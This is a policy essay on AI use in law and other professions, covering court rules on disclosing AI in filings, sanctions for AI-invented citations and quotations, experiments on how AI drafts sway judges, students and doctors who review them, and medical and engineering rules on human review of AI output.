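Starr later extended the requirement to people without lawyers and changed when the certificate is due. Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?* quotes the revised order, which requires the certificate when a lawyer or party first formally appears in the case. In the template, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, the lawyer promises that a person "will" check any AI language, including paraphrases and legal analysis. The promise covers more text, but the lawyer makes it before the filings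 are written. A lawyer might sign in January and use AI in a hurry the following December, with no new form as a reminder.

### Teaching lawyers or repeating Rule 11

Judges who issued such orders told Law360 that the orders teach lawyers and people representing themselves about the risks of AI and make its use more transparent (*Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*). The teaching argument is strongest for people without lawyers, who may never have heard of Rule 11. In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Benjamin, a county judge in Miami, defends the Miami order as a way to reinforce lawyers' longstanding duties of competence and candor without prohibiting AI.

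An order can also make misconduct easier to punish. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, where Rule 11 didn't apply, the court had to find something close to bad faith. A standing order that applied to every filing would have given the court a simpler ground for sanctions. A specific certificate helps in ordinary cases too, because showing that a lawyer certified a check that never happened is easier than arguing over whether an inquiry was "reasonable under the circumstances".

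Critics reply that most of this repeats Rule 11. They made that argument successfully in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In November 2023 the court proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had reviewed whatever it drafted. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), a material misrepresentation could have led the court to strike the document or sanction the lawyer. Some lawyers wanted a stricter rule, but many told the court that they were already responsible for accuracy. The court decided in June 2024 not to adopt the rule, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). It has since punished AI errors without such a rule, including by fining the lawyer in *Fletcher*.

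Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, came to a similar conclusion from experience. He withdrew his AI order almost a year after issuing it because he considered it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*. Coleman, Johnston and Fuentes belong to the same federal court, so a lawyer who files a case there can't know in advance whether the judge will have a ban, a reminder or no order.

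The orders' definitions of AI also cause problems. UNC Law Library observes that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI, although Westlaw and Lexis have used some form of AI to rank search results for decades. A standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) requires disclosure of AI used "in any capacity", with a certificate of review under penalty of perjury. Read literally, it covers an ordinary database search. *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, covers too little. It bans AI in preparing any filing but exempts information from Westlaw, Lexis, Google and Bing, all of which now offer AI-written answers.

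A broad definition also makes disclosure less useful. If every lawyer who searches a database discloses AI use, the judge can't use the disclosures to tell which briefs need a closer look. If only some lawyers disclose, judges may distrust the honest ones, and other lawyers may avoid good tools or keep quiet about them. Legal scholars told Law360 that orders might discourage lawyers from using AI and create more barriers for people who can't afford a lawyer.

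### Why New York and Florida dropped disclosure

New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence rejected bans because they would prevent valuable uses and because people could break them without realizing it, since software companies are building AI into everyday programs. The committee rejected disclosure because it could see no case in which disclosure would help. A lawyer who files false material faces sanctions whether or not AI wrote it, and if the lawyer has checked everything, the committee considered the use of AI "irrelevant".

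The weakness in this argument is that a judge opening a brief doesn't know whether a careful or a careless lawyer wrote it. Disclosure might help a busy clerk decide which citations to look up first, but only if careless lawyers disclosed as reliably as careful ones, which seems unlikely. The committee also left judges free to ask about AI after they find a suspicious citation, when the answer is more useful.

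The committee had proposed a rule about generative AI, but the version New York adopted covers AI in general, which it defines to include systems that only make predictions or recommendations. That breadth does little harm because the rule only repeats the duty to check. A disclosure rule that broad would have forced lawyers to report almost every search. Part 161 also leaves judges some discretion, so it is less clear than Florida's order about what happens to a disclosure rule like Justice Maslow's.

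In Miami, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) replaced the January order in May. Broward issued a matching order the same week, according to WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026). About a week later, Florida's Supreme Court barred local courts from requiring AI disclosure or certification, effective June 15, because they had created what it called a "patchwork" of obligations. On June 1, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) rescinded that court's own order for Brevard and Seminole counties.

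The justices called the local orders "reasonable" and kept the part that supporters valued most, an explicit duty with explicit penalties. Florida judges can now impose sanctions for a false citation without establishing whether AI produced it. That seems the better solution, since courts have a legitimate interest in accurate citations however a lawyer got them.

### A disclosure rule that a lawyer ignored

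In June 2024 Starr's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, adopted a rule for all its judges, effective that September. *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page. A party who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it was prepared with generative AI. A judge has held that the rule doesn't apply to complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024).

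Lawyer Javier Perez broke this rule in *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc.* (2025), a job dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He represented Joy Wilson, who was trying to show that her old position resembled a new one. He asked ChatGPT to compare the two job descriptions and put the results in her sworn declaration. ChatGPT had invented 11 statements about the old job, which Perez presented as exact quotations. He had both job descriptions and could have checked the quotations against them. His brief relied on the declaration and didn't disclose the use of AI, so he had falsely certified that he hadn't used it.

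KIPP's lawyers noticed that the quotations did not exist. Judge Ed Kinkeade found that Perez had violated both the disclosure rule and Rule 11. Perez had to pay for the reply that exposed the problem and take two hours of courses on AI. Kinkeade based the sanctions on the false facts and the Rule 11 violation, though Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) emphasized the missing disclosure. The disclosure rule had not led Perez to disclose the use of AI or check its output, and Kinkeade could have imposed the same sanctions without it.

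The neighboring court in eastern Texas has also had trouble getting lawyers to verify AI content, though a local rule has required them to since at least early 2024. In 2025 the court reported "an increasing number of filings" with unverified AI content and planned to revise the rule from December 1, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment*.

Both examples show that a rule can fail, but they don't show how often, because a court has nothing to report when a lawyer reads the rule, looks up a citation and deletes a fake case before filing.

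### Why a rising count proves little

Walter uses the growing national count of AI hallucination cases to argue that disclosure requirements "are not working". But the count could rise even if every order worked, because people now file far more AI-written text.

The best evidence of that increase comes from Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check a random sample of 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, including complaints by lawyers. Pangram flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

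The 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 served as a check on false alarms, since hardly anyone could have used a modern chatbot to write them. Pangram flagged one of them. The 2026 figure is rough because the sample has only 200 complaints a year, and the usual margin of error puts it between about 13% and 24%. The complaints came from a public archive with relatively few filings by people without lawyers, so the true share is higher if those people use AI more than lawyers do.

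Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy study Shah and Levy cited did not test Pangram on legal text, and that detectors are more likely to flag writing by people who learned English as a second language. The 800 older complaints largely answer the worry about false alarms because they are legal text, but they can't show how many AI-written complaints Pangram missed, especially ones a person had edited. Shah and Levy also found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in 2025, up from a long-term average of about 11%. The response notes, more convincingly, that debt and politics may explain part of that rise.

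*The New Pro Se* (2026) used a different method and flagged a net 13.9% of recent complaints by people without lawyers, excluding those on standard forms. The flagged complaints contained more citations than the others, so they had more chances for error. Neither study measured how many citations were false.

Suppose a court receives 10,000 briefs a year. In 2023, lawyers use AI to help write 1% of them, and 10% of those 100 briefs cite a fake case, so the court receives 10 bad briefs. The court then issues an order that halves the share of AI-assisted briefs that cite a fake case. By 2026, lawyers use AI to help write 18% of the briefs, and 5% of those 1,800 cite a fake case. The court now receives 90 bad briefs, nine times as many as before, even though its order worked well.

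Lawyer entries in Charlotin's database have grown faster than the share of flagged complaints, so the increase in AI text may not explain the whole rise in reported cases. But complaints are different from briefs, and judges and opponents now look for fake citations much harder than they did in 2023. A falling count would be just as hard to interpret, because it might mean that lawyers had started checking or that AI companies had improved their models.

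### A comparison within one court

Nobody seems to have published rates of false citations for courts with and without orders. A simple comparison would be weak evidence anyway, because a court may issue an order in response to an existing problem, and a judge who has written one probably looks harder for violations.

Researchers could avoid much of this by comparing judges within the same court. Federal trial courts usually assign cases to judges at random, so over time, judges with and without AI orders should receive similar cases from similar lawyers. Researchers would check every citation in a random sample of briefs from each group, rather than rely on what the judges had caught. If lawyers before judges with orders filed fewer false citations, the orders would be the likely reason. Researchers should also study each kind of order separately, since a reminder might work as well as a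 certificate.

The study would need many briefs, because fake cases are probably still uncommon. If 1% of briefs without an order cite a nonexistent case, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 0.5%. That is feasible, since software is good at finding citations to nonexistent cases. Checking whether lawyers have misused real cases would take much longer.

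A court could run a cleaner experiment through its electronic filing system. When a lawyer uploads a brief, the system could randomly show no message, a reminder about fake citations, or a box to tick confirming that someone has opened every cited case. Unlike Starr's revised certificate, the message would appear just before filing, when the lawyer could still check the citations.

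## Does an AI draft change what its reviewer decides?

The second view assumes that a judge who has already decided a case can safely read an AI draft of the ruling. Supporters of the third view expect a fluent draft to hide weak points in the reasoning that the judge would have noticed while writing. Both claims are about how people behave, so experiments can test them.

Psychologists have long known of two ways a draft might mislead its reader. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or answer on a later decision. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced legal professionals tossed two dice before choosing a sentence, and the total influenced their choice. Thomson Reuters describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges that found anchoring and framing effects. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little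 scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Earlier research summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes it to limited attention.

An AI draft is often right, unlike a roll of the dice, which contains no information about a crime. Following a good draft is sensible, so the useful experiments show what reviewers do when the AI is wrong.

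### Law students checking debt cases

A court can enter a default judgment when the person sued never responds. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are usually the only people who might notice a defect. They handle up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year in these cases and spend about four minutes on each.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies suing over debts they had bought. In 4% of these cases, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented any judgment. The court should have reduced the award in 10% and required amended papers in 32%. The court had granted all 92 cases that the researchers drew from requests for default judgment, including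 six with major defects.

The team, based mostly at Stanford, then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", explains why and links to the passages it relies on. The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 26% less time per requirement on average.

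| What the students checked | Right without AI | Right with AI | AI alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the suit was in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
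| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Whether the amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance. The accuracy gains were statistically reliable only for the first three checks, in which a reviewer must search many pages for a particular fact.

The assistant hardly changed the students' overall accuracy on the last check, but it changed which mistakes they made. They caught 17 of 18 excessive requests with it and 11 without it, but they also objected more often to requests that were fine when they used it. Students using the assistant were slightly less accurate than the assistant alone. In the ownership check, students caught half of the six defects with or without the assistant. Only 11 reviews covered cases that should have failed outright, and students caught nine with the assistant and eight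 without it.

Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Students without AI found fault with 31% of the cases that needed no amendment, compared with 18% for students with AI. Fewer false alarms help plaintiffs with sound claims, which is different from protecting debtors who never came to court.

The students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Those losses were smaller than the gains from its correct advice.

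These results are good evidence that AI can help people verify facts. They are weaker evidence about judgment, because every requirement had an answer that the researchers could look up in the file. The students also had ten minutes per case, a checklist and only one session with the tool. A clerk who has used it for six months and rarely seen it fail may check less carefully. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court that should show whether this happens.

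The form of the AI's help may matter too. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI summaries, AI highlighting or no AI. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the students' time by 30% without a measured loss of quality. Summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Readers of a highlighted document still have the original text, so they can notice what the AI did not highlight.

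### Judges with a chatbot, and judges with a score

The largest experiment on judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

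Districts with more judges in the first group closed more cases. In a district where about a fifth of the judges had the chatbot and the training, the estimated increase was 6.3%, and appeals per closed case did not rise. If that fifth produced the whole increase, each of them would have closed nearly a third more cases. That effect is surprisingly large, since they sent the chatbot only about five prompts a week and the average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month. The court records also cover only one year after the training began, so the estimate needs confirmation.

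The researchers had GPT compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training. GPT chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and targeted training, compared with 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers, who didn't know which opinions came later, made the same choice as GPT about 71% of the time. None of these measures shows whether the chatbot changed who won. A well-written opinion can favor the wrong party, and higher courts will take years to review enough of these rulings to show how many they reverse.

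The chat logs show more about delegation. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text, which the second view permits. In another fifth, judges asked the tool to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. These judges had all heard a lecture on legal ethics and technology. The targeted training moved them toward narrower tasks, so instruction can affect how judges use AI even if it doesn't keep all of them within permitted uses.

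American judges have more experience with risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research and found that the scores had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrode the scores, and there is little evidence on when doing so made decisions better or worse.

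This somewhat supports the second view, since it shows that judges don't simply obey a computer. But a risk score is easier to ignore than a draft. Judges have to make and explain the decision whether or not they agree with a score, whereas judges given a finished draft can sign it if they agree but have to discard its reasons and start again if they don't. Neither the Pakistani experiment nor the research on scores tested whether judges given a draft for one side would rule differently from judges given a draft for the other.

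### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have come closer to that test because they can plant a wrong diagnosis and see who accepts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

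| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right or wrong | |
|---|---|---|
| | Right | Wrong |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a trained radiologist. It can't show how often AI would mislead radiologists in practice, because its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time and no hospital should buy a product with that error rate.

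Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished, which about 70% did. One group saw error-free suggestions, while the other saw suggestions in which the researchers had secretly inserted serious mistakes. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

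Good advice can also add less for people who are already experts in the field. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased AI output sharply reduced the benefit. A new judge with an unfamiliar patent case might likewise gain the most from an AI draft and be the least able to notice its flaws.

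Judges have one protection that these doctors lacked. When both sides of a contested case have lawyers, each lawyer argues against the other side's answer, so a judge who has read both briefs knows the main objections before seeing any draft. That protection is missing in a default judgment and weak when one side has no lawyer.

### Writing assistants that shift opinions

Experiments on ordinary writers bear more directly on the claim that drafting is part of deciding. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people online to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favor one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

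*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, extended this to political questions such as the death penalty. Its two experiments included 2,582 people, some of whom saw biased autocomplete suggestions as they typed. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved toward the assistant's position by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading prewritten arguments. The researchers' explanation is that people come to hold a biased view by writing it out themselves.

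If that is right, it supports part of the third view, because writing would then affect belief, and a tool could influence belief through the writing. But these participants had not heard evidence or studied the law, and their answers had no consequences. A judge who has sat through a five-day trial should be harder to sway than someone writing a paragraph about felon voting.

The researchers also biased the assistants on purpose. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even a supposedly neutral assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer. An assistant prompted to deny a motion, as in Schlegel's workflow, is one-sided at the judge's request.

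The best evidence on wording comes from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). In its main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for them, using only the rating, only the list or only their paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

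Participants edited the AI's draft just 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. The rate stayed below 30% even when the model had received only a number and had to make up the reasons. A judge who types "deny the motion" gives a program about as little information. Many participants may have been happy with reasons they hadn't thought of, which does less harm in a political survey than in a ruling.

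### Does deciding first protect a reviewer?

The British participants wrote down their own opinions before they saw the AI's version. Most of them still didn't rewrite its text, but the study's editing figures can't show whether their opinions changed. The most useful experiment on that question is one on doctors.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions without help. They then saw an AI answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

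In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 and gave it up in 17, so deciding first did not reliably protect a correct decision, even among specialists who had made it only a few minutes earlier. Deciding first may still have helped, since the radiologists did worse when given wrong suggestions. But the radiologists had a different task, and Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer before giving its own.

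People without professional training show a similar pattern. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then learned what an AI had answered. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. The AI was biased, so many of these changes made the participants' answers more biased.

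In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the order in a randomized trial where AI gave some clinicians a first opinion and others a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups made better diagnoses than clinicians with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These average scores don't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong, which is the case that matters most here.

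Deciding first also protects less if the reviewer tells the tool what they decided. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a clinician's view as though it were independent analysis. That could reinforce the confirmation bias that Schlegel warns judges about.

### Citations, warnings and other remedies

Worledge and colleagues gave their assistant citations so that users could catch its mistakes. They cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely too much on wrong answers, while explanations that helped people check the evidence reduced this overreliance. In their own experiment, users caught most of the assistant's errors.

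Citations worked less well for the dermatologists. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no supporting source kept their answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought at least one source supported the AI kept theirs only 8 out of 23 times. Both groups had looked at the sources, because the experiment required them to rate each one. However, the researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, and the questions where a wrong answer had plausible support may have been harder.

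The two results are consistent if citations help most when the answer is a fact on the page. A student who opens a complaint can see whether the last payment was in 2019 or 2022, but a physician has to decide whether a general guideline fits a particular patient, much as a lawyer has to decide whether a real case supports a proposition. A misleading description of a real case may therefore do more damage than an invented case, because a reader who looks up the real case may be reassured.

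Digital Watch reports that warning people about the autocomplete bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent their attitudes from shifting. Training changed how Pakistani judges used their chatbot but did not protect the 44 physicians from planted errors.

These experiments largely leave untested two remedies that legal writers favor. No experiment compared reviewers who saw one framing of a case with reviewers who saw several, and none randomly required some reviewers to justify their decision in writing. The dermatologists did rate sources, which was a step toward requiring reasons, but they still accepted well-supported mistakes. Mixon's test demands more, because the lawyer must write out the argument before opening the tool. It could work better, since a person who has worked through each step may notice where the draft departs from their reasoning.

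### How much can a reviewer add?

Suppose a court uses AI to draft 1,000 rulings on simple claims, and 50 have the wrong result. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20, but also makes 1% of the 950 correct drafts wrong, which adds nine or ten. About 30 rulings end up wrong. A less careful reviewer who catches only 20% of the errors leaves 40 and adds the same nine or ten, for a total of about 50, which is as many as the court would have had with no review.

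| How the court decides 1,000 cases | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|
| A person works without AI and errs 8% of the time | 80 |
| AI drafts, with no review | 50 |
| AI drafts, and the reviewer catches 20% of errors | About 50 |
| AI drafts, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors | About 30 |

Both kinds of reviewer resemble people in the experiments. The inexperienced radiologists resisted about 20% of the wrong suggestions, and the Los Angeles students caught most of their assistant's mistakes. When checking amounts, the students also seem to have overruled some correct recommendations, since they did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

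With these numbers, even the court with the poor reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the court without AI. Supporters of the fourth view can use that to argue for letting the AI decide. The result helps supporters of the second view less, because the reviewer is supposed to decide, and in the third row the reviewer adds nothing to accuracy.

As AI drafts become more accurate, they become harder for a reviewer to improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, the careful reviewer would correct six but introduce errors into about ten good ones, leaving the court with 14 errors instead of 10. That reviewer would need to catch 99% of the errors to keep the total from rising. A court could have people review only the cases where the AI's confidence is low or a party objects, or it could require a second person to approve any change.

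The public may not notice whether review does any good, so a court could regain public confidence by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a person's. Adding a human reviewer with the final say closed this gap overall, even when the reviewer gave the algorithm's recommendation minimal scrutiny.

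The arithmetic also assumes that every case has a right answer. That is reasonable when a debt is too old to sue over, but not when either side could properly win. In a case like that, the draft might determine the outcome even if the reviewer makes no error.

### A trial with drafts for both sides

Existing experiments show fairly clearly that people leave most AI wording unchanged. They also show that wrong advice can change professionals' answers, at least in medicine, and that deciding before seeing the advice only partly prevents this. They don't show whether a draft ruling changes what an experienced judge decides.

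An experiment could test whether an AI draft changes a judge's decision by giving judges simulated case files balanced enough that either result would be defensible. A computer would randomly attach an AI draft favoring the plaintiff or the defendant. One group of judges would read the draft along with the file. A second would record a result before seeing the draft, and a third would record a result and write a paragraph explaining it before seeing the draft. A fourth would rule without a draft, to check that the files were balanced. If judges ruled for the plaintiff more often when they received a draft favoring the plaintiff, the draft would be affecting who won.

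Suppose that in the first group, 60% of judges with a plaintiff's draft ruled for the plaintiff, and 40% of those with a defendant's draft did. If having judges record a result first halved that 20-point gap, researchers would need about 3,100 rulings across the first two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. With ten files each, that would take about 310 judges, or somewhat more if each judge's rulings tend to follow a pattern. The Pakistani experiment enrolled five times as many judges.

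The researchers should also include files with a clear answer and plant a flaw in the draft, such as a missing controlling case, to measure how often judges in each group notice it. Every judge who receives AI drafts would have to receive them for the same share of files. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how judges may respond more to recommendations when a larger share of their cases include one, which could distort the comparison.

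If the gap disappeared once judges recorded a result, that would be good evidence for the second view's rule. If it disappeared only when they wrote out their reasons, the evidence would favor the third view, since a one-line note before drafting would not be enough.

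## Does the line work in medicine, engineering, public decisions and war?

Nobody has yet run that trial on judges, but other professions also need to know whether a person really decided something that software drafted. American engineers were discussing the problem by 1990. The rules in these professions differ on what shows that a person made the decision, and some require more than a signature.

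### Notes and replies that doctors sign

AI does two main kinds of writing for doctors. It listens to an appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record, and it drafts replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's website. The doctor signs the note or sends the reply, and remains responsible for the patient's care.

A doctor can check a note more easily than a judge can check a summary of evidence, because the doctor was there when the patient spoke. If a patient mentioned that her chest felt tight on the stairs and the note leaves this out, the doctor may remember it. The doctor is less likely to remember it when signing the note in the evening, after seeing twenty other patients, and the next doctor to open the record will have only the text.

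California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out both if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

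The test of human involvement is therefore whether a qualified person read the text, and the law doesn't define how carefully they must read it. For example, a patient on a blood thinner might ask which painkiller she can use for a sore knee, and the AI draft might suggest ibuprofen, which raises her risk of bleeding. A doctor who skims the draft for tone may send it without a notice, and the patient has little reason to question advice that seems to come from her doctor.

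Doctors do miss such mistakes. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages and planted errors in four of the AI drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of them. The study was small, but it tested almost exactly what the exemption in AB 3030 relies on.

### Could a clinician review the basis?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed test for software, not doctors. The agency regulates many clinical decision-support programs as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some of them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding FDA guidance whose current version dates from January 29, explains which programs are exempt.

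An exempt program may not analyze medical images or continuous signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information and support a professional, since programs that advise patients still count as devices. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the program. This last condition most resembles the line between drafting and deciding.

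To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that a program's maker explain in plain language what information the program uses, how the maker developed it and how it performed in clinical studies. The program should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. A doctor could then see that a recommendation depends on a kidney test from last year, or that the studies included hardly anyone over 80.

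The agency does not believe a clinician can do this in an emergency, so it excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. Its reasons are that the clinician probably won't have time to review anything and that urgency makes automation bias worse. The agency will leave alone a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few standard facts, but it will regulate one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

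The new guidance is looser in another respect. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that exempt software could previously offer only a list of treatments. The FDA now won't enforce its device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. That spares doctors from reading pointless alternatives. But deciding whether only one treatment is appropriate can be the hardest part of a case, and a doctor who sees one option may not realize that the program has already made that decision.

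One of the FDA's examples resembles the second view of judging. A program may draft the summary of a radiology report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, if it works from findings the radiologist has already made and the radiologist revises and finalizes the text. If the program reads the scan itself, the FDA oversees it as a device. A judge could likewise find the facts first and give AI only those findings to write up. American courts have no rules like the FDA's to govern a program that reads the trial record itself.

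The main weakness of the test is that the FDA considers whether a clinician could review a recommendation, and many who could will not. The agency suggests that some developers test how people use their products, but it doesn't generally require proof that users catch mistakes. The dermatologists described earlier saw the AI's sources and still gave up some correct answers. The guidance also doesn't directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots, according to Frier Levitt, another law firm, and those tools do most of AI's writing in medicine.

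### Denying care and renewing prescriptions

Health insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, also in force since January 2025, lets them use AI but does not let the AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

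SB 1120 requires more than AB 3030 because it lists what the person must consider. An earlier scandal at the insurer Cigna shows why that matters. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, using software that flagged treatments that didn't match the diagnosis. A licensed doctor had formally made every denial, but the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the report. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

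Nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so a log of reviewing times can show that a doctor isn't deciding. Longer times are much weaker evidence that a doctor is deciding, because the doctor could leave each file open for three minutes while answering email.

Patients and their doctors could challenge bad denials, as an opposing lawyer would challenge a bad brief, but they rarely do. KFF, a health research group, has found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims.

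Utah has gone further and let AI make some medical decisions. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which Doctronic, a company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions. As announced, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI may renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's review. The pilot excludes controlled substances.

This applies the fourth view to medicine, and it usefully tests the AI before doctors stop checking its work. If the doctors find no mistakes in 250 renewals, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Few of the rules that depend on human review are supported by a figure like this. Still, the result would be consistent with as many as 120 mistakes in the next 10,000 renewals, and the first 250 patients may not include anyone taking the rare combination of drugs that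 causes trouble.

### Engineers must control the work as it happens

An engineer seals a design much as a lawyer signs a brief. American licensing rules require the engineer to have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as being actively engaged "from conception to completion" and either making the engineering decisions personally or directing the people who make them. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* quotes the part of the definition that matters most for AI, under which reviewing documents after someone has prepared them, without involvement in the design, is not enough.

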